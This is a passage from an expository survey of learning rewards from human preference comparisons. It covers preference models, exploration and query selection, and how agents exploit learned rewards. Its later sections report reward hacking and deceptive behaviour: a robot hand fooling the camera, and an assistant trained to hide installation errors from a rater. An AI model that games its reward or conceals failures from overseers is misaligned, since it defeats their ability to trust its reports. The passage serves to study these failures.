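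A more direct test used pairs with the same difference in partial return. People still tended to favour the clip in which the van's position improved more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

The regret model also led to better rewards. With 18 to 90 answers, it produced near-optimal driving more often than partial return did. With about 180 or more, both models always succeeded, although regret usually did slightly better. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons purely to improve partial return's results, and without that batch, partial return led to worse driving than choosing every move at random.

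This is good evidence that people care about where a clip leads. It is weaker evidence for regret in particular, because other models that count the final position might fit just as well. The participants also knew the exact rewards and could see the whole map. Regret is hard to calculate on larger problems, since the learner must recompute the best policy whenever its estimate of the reward changes. Knox and colleagues used an approximation they had tested only on small grids.

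### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

If people do not judge by partial return, it is surprising that the 2017 method worked so well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. When people judge by regret but the program assumes partial return, the number it fits to each step is an estimate of the step's advantage relative to the best policy. The program then uses that number as a reward.

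In the corridor where every step gives a reward of −1, a step right has an advantage of 0. A step left has an advantage of −2, because that step and the step back each give −1. A robot that treats these advantages as rewards can get a total of at most 0, and only by always going right. This mistake therefore leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever the discount factor. It can even speed up learning, because the robot finds out immediately whether a step was good.

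Wrong estimates can cause problems. Comparisons do not determine the zero point, so the program might learn +1.5 for a step right and −0.5 for a step left. Each round trip then earns one point, so the robot can get stuck stepping back and forth, in the same endless loop as with generous praise. If every loop loses points, the robot is instead biased toward ending the run, even when it should carry on.

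Knox and colleagues compared two uses of the learned numbers in 1,080 training runs on small grids. One agent treated them as rewards, and the other took the action with the highest number. The agents performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict which agent would do better from whether the most rewarding loop gained or lost points.

So the mistake does little harm as long as the best action in each state scores close to 0. Including steps after the end of a run in the training clips, with their reward fixed at 0, moved the scores closer to this but not all the way. A program that followed the regret model supplied all the answers, so the experiment shows what happens if people judge by regret but doesn't test whether they do.

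The same idea offers another interpretation of chatbot training. Developers usually treat each answer as a separate task, which amounts to setting the discount factor to 0, although a conversation has many turns. If labellers judge by regret, the score is already an advantage that accounts for the rest of the conversation, so choosing the answer with the highest score is correct. The code is the same under both interpretations, but this one requires labellers to consider how an answer will affect later turns, and someone comparing two isolated replies may not.

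### Teaching people to judge as the method assumes

Researchers can also try to change how people answer so that their preferences better fit the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the delivery van in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They showed some participants each clip's partial return or regret, trained others to calculate one of these, and only reworded the question for a third group. The table gives the share of answers that matched the target model.

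| Change | Intended model | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | Partial return | 49% | 75% |
| Showing the numbers | Regret | 56% | 76% |
| Training | Partial return | 54% | 76% |
| Training | Regret | 69% | 75% |
| Training, then a different game | Partial return | 60% | 86% |
| Training, then a different game | Regret | 73% | 73% |
| Rewording the question | Partial return | 55% | 65% |
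| Rewording the question | Regret | 70% | 69% |

Showing people the numbers works well but requires already knowing the reward, so it is only a proof of concept. Training is practical, and it had a clear effect when people stayed in the same game. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" shifted people's preferences somewhat towards partial return. Asking which path "reflects better decision-making" made no significant difference, perhaps because people already judged that way.

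The groups were small, with about 40 people each when the researchers showed the numbers and nine or ten in the other experiments. The researchers also excluded many people for misunderstanding the task or not paying attention, including 33 of 60 in the rewording experiment, so ordinary raters might respond less well.

Training people to use regret did not carry over to a new game, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to fatigue. On a seven-point scale of how hard it was to stay focused, people trained on regret averaged 2.4 and those trained on partial return averaged 1.2. The regret group also felt less able to do the calculation. But untrained people's preferences already matched regret 73 per cent of the time, so there was less room for improvement.

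Closer agreement with the assumed model did not always lead to a better reward. People trained on partial return in the original game followed it closely, but the rewards learned from their answers were poor, probably because the clips included too few pairs in which only one van reached its destination. Adding 50 such pairs improved the results. Even a rater who follows the assumed model perfectly cannot supply information that the model loses.

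All of this changes the rater instead of the method, which is a problem if it also changes what the rater can express. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues respond that they leave the person's underlying goal alone and change only how the person turns it into answers. That distinction is clear in their experiments, where everyone learned the same rewards beforehand, but in ordinary use the person's goal is unknown, so nobody can check that it has stayed the same.

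The objection is stronger for partial return than for regret, because training people to ignore part of their judgement is harder to defend than training them to express a judgement they already hold. The partial-return training told people not to favour a path on the grounds that the van might score more later. A rater who follows that instruction cannot warn the learner about a car heading for a wall. The participants seem to have had doubts too, since they rated their agreement with the partial-return rule at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for the regret rule.

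### Learning the policy without a reward model

If answers reveal advantages, the learner may not need a reward at all. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, turn the regret model into a way of training the policy directly. They start from a form of reinforcement learning in which the agent also earns a bonus for varying its actions, with a number α setting the size of the bonus. In that setting, the advantage of an action and the probability with which the best policy takes it determine each other:

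A\*(s, a) = α ln π\*(a|s)

The learner can therefore replace the unknown advantages in the regret model with the policy's own probabilities. Each clip gets a score

S = Σ γᵗ α ln π(aₜ|sₜ)

and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first clip. Training adjusts the policy until these probabilities fit the answers, using the same loss as for a reward model. Direct Preference Optimization makes a similar substitution for a chatbot's answers, while this method covers sequences of actions.

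Suppose α and γ are both 1, and the delivery robot goes right with probability p at every position. A clip of two steps right scores 2 ln p, and a clip of two steps left scores 2 ln(1 − p). At p = 0.5, the formula predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. If they choose the clip going right 94 per cent of the time, the loss is lowest at p = 0.8, so the robot learns to go right without receiving a reward.

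This approach also keeps the zero point from drifting. The probabilities of all actions in a state must add up to 1, so the learner cannot raise every score by the same amount. Hejna and colleagues prove that the method finds the best policy when given unlimited answers from raters who follow the regret model.

With limited data, however, many policies fit the answers equally well, including some that favour actions that appear in no clip. One way to limit this is to measure the policy against a reference policy. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) does this by replacing π in the formula with the ratio of the new policy's probability to the reference policy's.

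On simulated robot-arm tasks learned from camera images, contrastive preference learning matched methods that use reinforcement learning. It ran 1.6 times as fast with a quarter of the parameters. With more comparisons per clip, it did better on five of six tasks.

### A model between partial return and regret

The regret model expects raters to know what perfect behaviour looks like. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, published in August 2026, ask for less. They assume that a person adds up the rewards in a clip and then estimates how the agent they are watching will do afterwards:

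G = R + γᴸ⁻¹ Q̂(last state, last action)

Here L is the number of steps in the clip, R covers all but the last step, and Q̂ is the person's estimate, which may be wrong by a limited amount. The difference between two clips' G values goes into the same formula as before. If a robot always turns back just before the desk, a clip that ends at position 4 looks good under the regret model, because a perfect robot would finish from there. Under the model that uses Q̂, the clip looks poor to someone who knows how the robot behaves.

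Unlike regret, G does not subtract the value of the starting position, so a clip that starts beside the desk can win even if the robot then rolls away from the desk. Assmus and colleagues prove that such comparisons still point the policy in the right direction on average, provided the clips come from the current policy and the estimates of the future are accurate.

SP3O learns in a cycle:

1. The policy acts, and a program cuts its trajectories into clips and pairs them at random.
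2. Several raters compare each pair. If 40 out of 50 prefer the first clip, the estimated difference in G is ln(40/10), or about 1.4.
3. The program makes the actions in better clips more likely and those in worse clips less likely, in proportion to the difference. It limits how much the policy can change in each round.

The best clip length depends on how much raters can watch. In the same viewing time, they can compare more short clips than long ones, which reduces the effect of chance, but they must rely more heavily on guesses about the future. In tests on a simulated running robot, the best length grew as the viewing budget increased, as the theory predicts.

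Assmus and colleagues compared SP3O with other methods that need no reward model. On three simulated robots, it outperformed them on the longest runs with at least one of the three clip lengths they tried. They also trained a language model to write less toxic text by comparing sentences instead of whole passages. SP3O beat an online version of Direct Preference Optimization and performed about as well as P3O on short passages. It learned faster as the passages got longer, while the other two slowed down.

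Programs gave all the answers, and in the robot tests the program calculated future value from the rewards the robot went on to earn. The results therefore support the learning algorithm but do not test whether people judge as the model assumes. The method also needs far more answers than people could provide. With 1,000-step runs, 50-step clips and 50 votes per pair of clips, a single training run takes about 4.5 million votes, whereas Christiano and colleagues used 700 comparisons per robot task. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits only tasks where feedback is easy to get, and suggest using AI raters.

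### When raters make mistakes or disagree

A correct preference model describes how people tend to judge, but individual answers can still be wrong. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, cite studies in which labellers disagreed about 25 per cent of the time, and put realistic error rates between 5 and 38 per cent. If two labellers make independent mistakes equally often, disagreement on a quarter of the pairs means that each is wrong about 15 per cent of the time. Christiano and colleagues allowed for fewer errors. They assumed that 10 per cent of answers are random, half of which would be wrong, giving an error rate of only 5 per cent.

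Earlier work cited by Rajaram and colleagues found that significant damage can occur when just 10 per cent of labels are wrong. Their method, SARA, tries to reduce this damage by ignoring which clip won each comparison. It puts all the preferred clips in one group and all the rejected clips in another, and trains a network to tell the groups apart. The agent's reward is then the similarity between its behaviour and the preferred group as a whole, so a few clips in the wrong group matter less.

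Rajaram and colleagues tested SARA on human comparisons of simulated robots, after deliberately making 0, 10, 20 or 40 per cent of the labels wrong. SARA's results stayed stable with up to 20 per cent of labels wrong, while competing methods lost as much as 73 per cent of their performance on some datasets. At 40 per cent, every method got worse. Because SARA groups clips by label, the better of two terrible clips counts as preferred, and the worse of two excellent clips as rejected. The approach therefore depends on the preferred clips being better overall than the rejected ones.

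These tests added errors at random, which more data can average out. Tired raters who stop looking at the end of each clip make the same mistake repeatedly, so more answers from them would only make the learner more confident in the wrong reward.

Disagreement may also mean that people want different things. Suppose 60 per cent of raters want the delivery robot to hurry and 40 per cent want it to drive carefully. A reward model fitted to all their answers scores the hurried clip higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. A robot that maximises this reward will hurry every time, although four in ten raters preferred otherwise.

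## Choosing which behaviour to show and exploring with few labels

Even a rater with a clear goal and steady judgement can judge only what the agent has done, so the agent's exploration limits what anyone can teach it. This is why agents made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge with comparisons alone.

Labels are also scarce, because each one takes a person several seconds. Researchers have tried to get more out of each label by changing which clips the person sees and how the agent explores. Most of this work uses simulated robots, and in nearly all of it a program gives the labels instead of a person.

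### PEBBLE: exploring before the first question

An untrained robot moves at random. Its clips all show much the same twitching, so the first answers teach the reward model little. Ibarz and colleagues got round this with demonstrations, but those require someone who can do the task. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, instead let the agent explore on its own before anyone judges it. For the first 10,000 steps, it earns a bonus for reaching states unlike those it already knows:

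bonus(s) = ln ‖s − sₖ‖

Here sₖ is the k-th nearest neighbour of the current state s among the states in the agent's memory, and the bars stand for the distance between them. The further the agent gets from familiar states, the larger the bonus. By the time the person sees the first pair of clips, the robot has a range of behaviour to show.

PEBBLE also reuses old experience, through an "off-policy" algorithm that stores every step and learns from it many times. The algorithms that Christiano and colleagues chose in 2017 learn from recent behaviour and then discard it, which helps them cope with a changing reward but means they need a lot of practice.

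Each stored step carries a reward from the reward model in use at the time, so that reward can become outdated. Suppose an early model gave a step towards the open staircase a reward of 0.8, and after more comparisons the model gives it −0.5. Training on the stored 0.8 would still encourage the policy to move towards the stairs. PEBBLE therefore recalculates the reward of every stored step whenever the reward model changes. On a four-legged robot, this relabelling improved performance considerably, and the early exploration improved it further.

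Lee and colleagues ran their tests on three simulated walking and running robots, with a program as the labeller and ten runs per setting. With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE's agents did as well as agents trained with the same algorithm on the true reward. An updated version of the 2017 method did worse than its own true-reward counterpart, even with up to 2,100 comparisons.

The researchers also labelled some clips themselves, spending at most an hour on each behaviour. They taught the one-legged hopper to do a backflip with 50 comparisons, compared with the 900 used in 2017. They taught a four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200 comparisons, and a two-legged walker to use both legs with another 200. The walker had earned top scores by moving on one leg when trained on the standard hand-written reward. As in 2017, the evidence for the new behaviours is videos, and the labellers knew the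 algorithm well.

These numbers were striking in 2021, but they don't hold for harder tasks. Later tests on simulated robot arms often allowed 10,000 or more answers per task. Christiano and colleagues measured three to five seconds per comparison, so 10,000 answers would take a person 8 to 14 hours.

### Which clips to show

The simplest rule is to pick pairs at random. The 2017 method instead picked pairs for which its three reward models gave conflicting predictions. PEBBLE added an entropy rule, which picks pairs where the first clip's predicted chance of winning is closest to 50 per cent. The two rules can select different pairs. If three models give the first clip a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of winning, their predictions conflict strongly. If all three give it 50 per cent, only the entropy rule would pick the pair, because the predictions are identical.

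Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) tried these rules with PEBBLE on the four-legged robot in *B-Pref*, a set of standard tests for methods that learn from comparisons. Disagreement and entropy beat random choice. A rule that spread the questions over clips as different as possible did no better than random and took longer to compute. The PEBBLE experiments had found no gain from disagreement or entropy on simpler robots.

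Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation for such small gains. They used PEBBLE to train an agent to cross a square as quickly as possible, and plotted the chosen clips. Clips chosen at random or by disagreement tended to come from places the current policy rarely visited. The answers could improve the reward model overall without helping the agent choose its next move. If the delivery robot is wavering between positions 1 and 2, a question about position 4 may be very informative without helping it choose between them.

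Hu and colleagues' method, QPA, picks pairs at random from only the latest runs, usually the last ten. It also takes half of the policy's training data from those runs, and cuts each labelled pair into many shorter ones so that one answer yields more training examples. When a program supplied the labels, QPA beat PEBBLE on all six walking and running tasks. Performance fell when they drew 20 or 50 per cent of the questions from the agent's whole history.

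This explanation can't cover every case. Hu and colleagues point out that the mismatch does not arise when an algorithm learns only from fresh experience. The 2017 method learned this way, yet choosing by disagreement still did worse than choosing at random on some of its tasks.

### A bonus for uncertainty

If the person sees only recent behaviour, the agent's own exploration matters even more. PEBBLE explores for its own sake only at the start. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, keep the agent exploring during training, and steer it towards behaviour that the labels have not yet settled. Their method, RUNE, trains three reward models and gives the agent

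r = r̂_mean + βₜ · r̂_std, with βₜ = β₀(1 − ρ)ᵗ

The first term is the average of the three predictions and the second is their standard deviation, which measures how much they differ. The weight βₜ shrinks with each training step t, at a rate set by ρ, so the agent gradually stops exploring and concentrates on the predicted reward.

Suppose the three models predict 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 for a step right, and all predict 0.4 for a step left. The average prediction is 0.4 for both steps, but the predictions for the step right have a standard deviation of about 0.22. With β₀ = 0.05, the value used in the experiments, the step right earns an extra 0.011. This bonus is small, but it can determine which action is chosen when two look equally good, and it adds up over many steps.

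Liang and colleagues tested the bonus on seven simulated robot-arm tasks, each with two label budgets. A program supplied the labels without error. In all 14 settings, agents with the bonus did at least as well as those without it. With 500 labels, for example, the bonus raised success at closing a door from 80 to 100 per cent.

The pattern is consistent, but the individual gains are uncertain. Each figure averages five runs. The 80 per cent figure has a standard deviation of 40 points, which four perfect runs and one complete failure would produce, so a single bad run may account for the whole difference.

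### Simulated teachers who make mistakes

Synthetic labellers normally make no mistakes, but people do. B-Pref therefore includes simulated teachers with different weaknesses.

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Always picks the clip with the higher true reward |
| Noisy | Picks each clip with the probability given by the Bradley-Terry formula |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time |
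| Skipping | Gives no answer when both clips are poor |
| Undecided | Calls a tie when the rewards are close |
| Short-sighted | Gives more weight to the end of a clip |

The short-sighted teacher multiplies the weight by 0.9 for each step back from the end of a clip, so the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about two thirds of the total weight.

Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE with the updated 2017 method under all six teachers. PEBBLE did better on most tasks, but both methods often did poorly with the noisy and mistaken teachers. The 2017 correction, which assumes that 10 per cent of answers are random, hardly helped PEBBLE with the mistaken teacher. On the four-legged robot, the skipping and undecided teachers led to better results than the perfect one. A tie from the undecided teacher is useful because the learner can infer that the two rewards are close, whereas the perfect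 teacher names a winner however small the difference.

People who can't see a difference may guess instead of calling a tie, and this can change which method performs best. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025), in *PB2*, changed the undecided teacher to answer at random when two clips have similar returns. With a perfect teacher, their method and QPA did about equally well. When the teacher guessed on pairs within 10 per cent of each other, their method scored about 750 on a walking task, compared with about 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE. Each result averages ten runs.

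A ranking of methods based on perfect answers is a poor guide to which method to use with people. QPA's rule is particularly weak with people because clips from the last few runs of one policy tend to look alike.

### Several agents instead of one

PB2 gets clearer differences by training three agents at once, all with the same reward model. One of them, the anchor, simply maximises the predicted reward. The other two also earn a bonus for behaving in a recognisable way:

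r = r̂(s, a) + λ ln q(i|s)

Here q(i|s) is the probability that a separate network, given only the state s, assigns to agent i having produced it. The bonus is −1.1λ when the network gives all three agents equal probability (q = 1/3) and 0 when it gives the correct agent a probability of 1. Each agent therefore gets the largest bonus in states the others rarely visit. An agent gets the bonus only while its predicted return is at least 90 per cent of the anchor's, which keeps it from being different but useless. The program then pairs clips from all three agents.

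The extra variety also helped on a simple navigation task with only four answers, where PB2 scored −211 and QPA −406 (higher is better). With ten answers, QPA was slightly ahead. On a maze task with eight answers, PB2 did worse than all four alternatives, though the scores varied widely between runs.

Driss and colleagues also tried giving each agent its own reward model instead of the bonus. The reward models were similar, and the agents did about as well as QPA. This matters for RUNE and for choosing questions by disagreement, because both treat agreement between models as a sign that the answer is known, but three networks trained on the same labels can agree and all be wrong.

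### Clips that are easy to tell apart

In *SENIOR*, Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) look for clear differences within one agent's behaviour. Their program draws random pairs of clips, keeps those in which the robot's gripper moves around most, and from these picks the pairs in which the directions of movement differ most. A person would learn little from watching an arm hover in one place, even though such a clip may score high on uncertainty.

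SENIOR also changes the exploration bonus, basing it on how often a position appears in the clips the labeller preferred, divided by how often it appears in the agent's recent experience. The bonus is therefore largest in places that the labeller seems to like and the agent seldom visits. RUNE would also send the agent to places unrelated to the task if the reward models disagreed about them. In a door-locking task, SENIOR's agent soon concentrated on the area around the lock, while RUNE's did not.

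On six simulated robot-arm tasks, with 250 or 1,000 answers each, the best version of SENIOR averaged a success rate of 97 per cent, compared with 53 to 70 per cent for five existing methods. After all the exploration had taken place in a simulator, Ni and colleagues ran the trained policies on a real arm. SENIOR opened a door in 85 per cent of 20 attempts, and the other methods did so in 30 to 55 per cent.

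The labels came from a program that never made mistakes, so these results don't test the claim that people find SENIOR's pairs easier to judge. They also show how poorly rankings carry over between papers. QPA and PEBBLE both averaged 53 per cent here, although QPA had clearly beaten PEBBLE in its own paper's tests, most of which used walking and running robots.

### Planning to learn

The methods so far reward the agent for exploring after it has acted. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, have it plan where to explore. The agent learns a model of how its surroundings respond to its actions, imagines many possible sequences of actions, and gives each one a score:

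score = Σ γᵗ (reward + λ₁ · reward uncertainty + λ₂ · prediction uncertainty) + γᴴ (value + λ₃ · value uncertainty)

The sum covers the H steps of the plan, and the last term estimates what happens afterwards. "Prediction uncertainty" measures how much several learned models' predictions of what will happen next differ. The agent carries out the first action of the best plan and then plans again. The program tends to ask about pairs that have a high predicted reward and for which the reward models' predictions are uncertain. Once the labels run out, the agent stops planning and follows an ordinary learned policy.

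On ten simulated robot-arm tasks, UBP2 had an average success rate of 76.1 per cent over all of training, compared with 60.8 per cent for RUNE. UBP2's planner reached 62.6 per cent without the uncertainty terms or the special choice of questions, so planning alone explains little of the lead. A program again supplied the labels.

Nabail and colleagues also removed the parts one at a time. Removing the reward-uncertainty term, the only one of the two uncertainty terms that RUNE has, hardly changed the average, which was 75.5. The average fell to 69.8 without the prediction-uncertainty term and to 69.3 with ordinary questions. These tests used five runs per task, so small differences mean little, but the results suggest that the choice of questions and the prediction-uncertainty term each mattered more than the reward-uncertainty term.

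### How many comparisons are needed

There is also a theoretical reason to choose pairs carefully. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied language models in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, assuming that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose two answers have true rewards of 5 and 6, and a labeller compares each of them with a weak answer whose reward is 0. In 1,000 comparisons each, the first would lose about seven times and the second two or three times, so it would take a great many labels to tell which is better. If the labeller compared the two answers directly, the better one would win 73 per cent of the time, and a few dozen labels would be enough.

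Because of such one-sided comparisons, the number of labels earlier algorithms needed in the worst case grew exponentially with the range of possible rewards, multiplying by about 2.7 for each extra point of range. Chen and colleagues prove that the number grows only polynomially for their algorithm, so doubling the range multiplies it by at most a fixed factor. The algorithm regularly replaces the opponent with a newer version of the model, so that new answers do not keep facing an opponent they easily beat.

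This seems to contradict PB2 and SENIOR, which look for clear differences. The conflict is partly resolved by the fact that two clips can look very different and still be almost equally good. Whether close pairs are useful also depends on how people make mistakes. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a labeller picks the better of two options of similar quality slightly more often than the worse one, so enough labels reveal the difference. The guessing teacher in the PB2 experiments picks each equally often, so its labels on close pairs don't show which is better. Experiments with programs as labellers can't settle which model is closer to how people behave.

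### Better information in more dangerous places

One way to avoid new exploration is to use recorded behaviour. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, first learn from recordings without rewards, then use a few comparisons to pick out the desired behaviour. But the person making the comparisons can judge only what the recordings contain.

An agent that explores for itself doesn't have this limit, but the experience it learns most from may also be the most dangerous. Nabail and colleagues note that trying things out is costly or risky in unsafe environments, so they want to learn from as few steps as possible. Yet their planner gives extra points to plans whose outcomes it cannot predict. They cite another method, UNISafe, that treats the same kind of uncertainty as a warning and uses it to build a safety filter. Planning in imagination does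 not remove the risk, because the agent still carries out the first step of each plan in its environment.

Suppose the delivery robot has never been near the open staircase beside position 3. None of its stored states resemble the stairs, its reward models give conflicting predictions about them, and it cannot predict what will happen there. PEBBLE's early exploration, RUNE's bonus and UBP2's planner would each make the robot more likely to approach the stairs. If it fell, a clip of the fall would be one of the most informative clips for a person to label.

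## How agents exploit errors in a learned reward

A reward model scores everything the agent does, including behaviour that no person has judged. Its score for the staircase that the delivery robot has never explored is a guess, and may be far too high. Such errors matter because training moves the policy towards whatever earns the most predicted reward, so it steers the robot to the states with the most inflated scores, rather than leaving it to reach them by chance. The same process produced the endless Pong rallies.

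### One overrated behaviour among three

Suppose the untrained delivery robot ends 49 per cent of its runs by leaving the parcel in the tray, which is worth 2, and another 49 per cent by handing it over at the desk, which is worth 10. In the remaining 2 per cent, it hits the desk at full speed and breaks the parcel, which is worth 0. Quick deliveries won most of the labelled comparisons, and no labelled clip showed a crash. The reward model has therefore learned to reward speed and scores the crash at 13, although it scores the tray and the desk correctly.

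This reward model would do well in an ordinary test because crashes are rare. It would correctly rank about 92 per cent of random pairs of runs that end differently.

The robot then trains with the drift penalty described earlier. Under this penalty, the best policy weights each behaviour's original probability by exp(predicted reward / β), so a smaller β makes the policy favour behaviours with high predicted reward more strongly.

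| Penalty β | Tray | Desk | Crash | Average predicted reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 11% | 82% | 7% | 9.3 | 8.4 |
| 1 | 0% | 55% | 45% | 11.3 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 6% | 94% | 12.8 | 0.6 |

Gentle training mostly replaces the tray with the desk, which is a real improvement, but harder training replaces the desk with the crash. The predicted reward rises throughout, so anyone who watches only that number will think training is going well. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example for text, in which training favours an output that started with a probability of 2 per cent.

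The harm depends on where the error is. If the reward model had overrated the tray by 3 points instead, the robot would still have ended up at the desk. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) derives a general version of this result for language models, in which errors among the best answers cause most of the harm and a reward model that ranks those answers correctly is good enough for training. So, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, a flawed reward model doesn't always make the true reward rise and then fall.

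### Accurate predictions and failed policies

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested how far a reward model's accuracy can be trusted. They used three simulated robots: an arm that reaches for a target, one that feeds a patient with a spoon, and one that scratches an itch on a patient's arm. A program compared runs by their true reward, and the reward model learned from 52,326 of these comparisons per task.

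| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the policy trained on the learned reward earned more predicted reward than the policy that did the task correctly, so the learning algorithm did not cause the failures. For feeding, the averages were 277 and 124.

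The reward model was also trained on a narrow range of behaviour, because its many comparisons were all the possible pairs of just 324 runs.

Tien and colleagues trace the failures to causal confusion, in which the reward model relies on something that merely accompanies success in the training data. In most feeding runs, the spoon approached from in front of the patient's face. If its position is measured in centimetres from the mouth, with negative numbers in front and positive numbers behind, then a higher number means the spoon is closer to the mouth as long as it stays in front. The reward model learned to reward higher numbers, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

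The reaching arm folded up and spun. In the training runs, speed was weakly correlated with high reward, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. The arm could spin much faster than in any of those runs, and at that speed even a small weight produced a large reward. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds improved reaching drastically, but this requires knowing which inputs are irrelevant. Removing them did not help with feeding, where the reward model's error involved the spoon's position, which is relevant to the task.

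Leaving out a relevant input did even more damage. When the reward model had no information about the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded 4 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent when the reward model had that information. Getting about 3 per cent of the labels wrong also made policies far worse, without lowering test accuracy much. One reward model with 99.5 per cent accuracy led to worse behaviour than another with 98.5 per cent.

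The labels in these experiments came from programs, and each task had only a few training runs. The confusion is also not inevitable, since the larger sets of comparisons produced a roughly correct reward for a running robot whose true reward depends almost entirely on its speed. But the experiments are strong evidence that a learned reward's accuracy on familiar behaviour is a poor predictor of what a policy will do once it trains on that reward.

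### Training a fresh agent on the same reward

A good policy does not prove that the reward is right either. Ibarz and colleagues found that new agents exploited a frozen reward model in three of nine Atari games. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues later looked for the causes in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023). They trained a simulated running robot with 2,000 comparisons generated by a program, froze the reward model, and used it to train new robots from scratch.

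McKinney and colleagues kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the original robot practised between rounds of labelling. Increasing its total practice from one million to eight million steps made the original robot better and the new ones worse. They hypothesise that, with more practice, the original robot was running well in most of the labelled clips, so the clips contained little information about how a new robot, which starts by flailing, could get to running. They did not find the same effect in a small grid world.

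The problem matters to anyone who reuses a reward model, as the developers of Rufus-Air did. The original agent may have succeeded partly because of the order in which it learned, with each new batch of labels correcting its latest mistakes, whereas a new agent trains only on the final reward.

McKinney and colleagues also tested averaging the rewards from five networks as a remedy. They used a grid with two rooms, where the agent earned true reward for staying in the inner one. The original agents mostly stayed inside, so the labels covered the outer room poorly, and a single network sometimes gave very high rewards to places there. Some new agents went to these places and earned almost no true reward. With the five-network average, every new agent did at least as well as the original.

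Averaging reduces errors that the networks do not share. If one network gives the crash into the desk a score of 13 and four give it 0, the average is 2.6 and the desk scores higher. If all five give the crash 13 because they learned from the same clips that speed is good, the average is still 13. Shared errors may be why averaging helps less with language models. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, averaged reward models from successive rounds of training and found no significant gain over using the latest one, although averaging helped more when the reward models were larger.

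### Behaviour that only looks good

Even a reward model that correctly predicts what a person would say can be wrong, because the person can be mistaken. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the work of Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, the hand moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. More labels from the same camera would not have helped. The team solved this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth.

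Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out when this happens in general. They assume that a rater sees only part of a run, forms a belief B about what really happened, and judges by the return she expects. With unlimited comparisons, the learner then recovers the apparent return instead of the true return G:

G_obs(run) = Σ B(possible run | what the rater saw) · G(possible run)

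Suppose a software assistant can try to install a program, and half of its attempts succeed. A success is worth 6, a failure with a visible error message is worth −4, and not trying is worth 0. A failure with a hidden error message is worth −6, because the user doesn't know that anything is broken. The rater reads only the log. If the log is empty, she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the assistant hid an error and a 90 per cent chance that it didn't try, so she values an empty log at −0.6.

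| What the assistant does | True average return | Apparent average return |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 2.7 |
| Does not try | 0 | −0.6 |

Training on her comparisons therefore teaches the assistant to hide errors. Hiding them would no longer increase its reward if she thought that more than two thirds of empty logs concealed a failure.

A suspicious rater creates the opposite problem. If successful installations leave no message, she may assume the assistant skipped the work, so the assistant learns to produce long logs that nobody wants to read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

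They call hiding errors "deceptive inflation" and the long logs "overjustification". They define both by splitting the rater's error into overestimation, E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G), and underestimation, E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs). A policy shows deceptive inflation if it looks better than the truly best policy and has a higher average E⁺. It shows overjustification if it performs worse than the best policy but has a lower average E⁻.

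Their main theorem compares a policy that looks best but is not with a truly best policy that does not look best. Relative to the second policy, the first must show at least one of the two problems. By definition, G_obs − G = E⁺ − E⁻. The policy that looks best has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the truly best one, so its G_obs − G is larger. This is possible only if its E⁺ is higher or its E⁻ is lower.

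The theorem assumes that a given situation always looks the same to the rater, and that she does not know how the policy behaves. An ideal reasoner who knew the policy exactly would not be fooled on average, but real raters do not reason ideally or know the policy exactly.

One remedy is to have the learner account for the rater's limited view. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small tests with a simulated rater whose beliefs the learner knew exactly. The ordinary method led to the wrong policy in all four. The adjusted method found the best policy in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck.

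This remedy cannot fix the remaining failure, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. The rater's answers therefore reveal only the average value of these two outcomes, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. However many answers the learner has, it cannot determine the two values separately, since it could raise one and lower the other without changing the average. Showing the rater whether the assistant suppressed errors would let the learner tell the two values apart, so it is the more reliable remedy where this is possible.

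### Over-optimisation in language models

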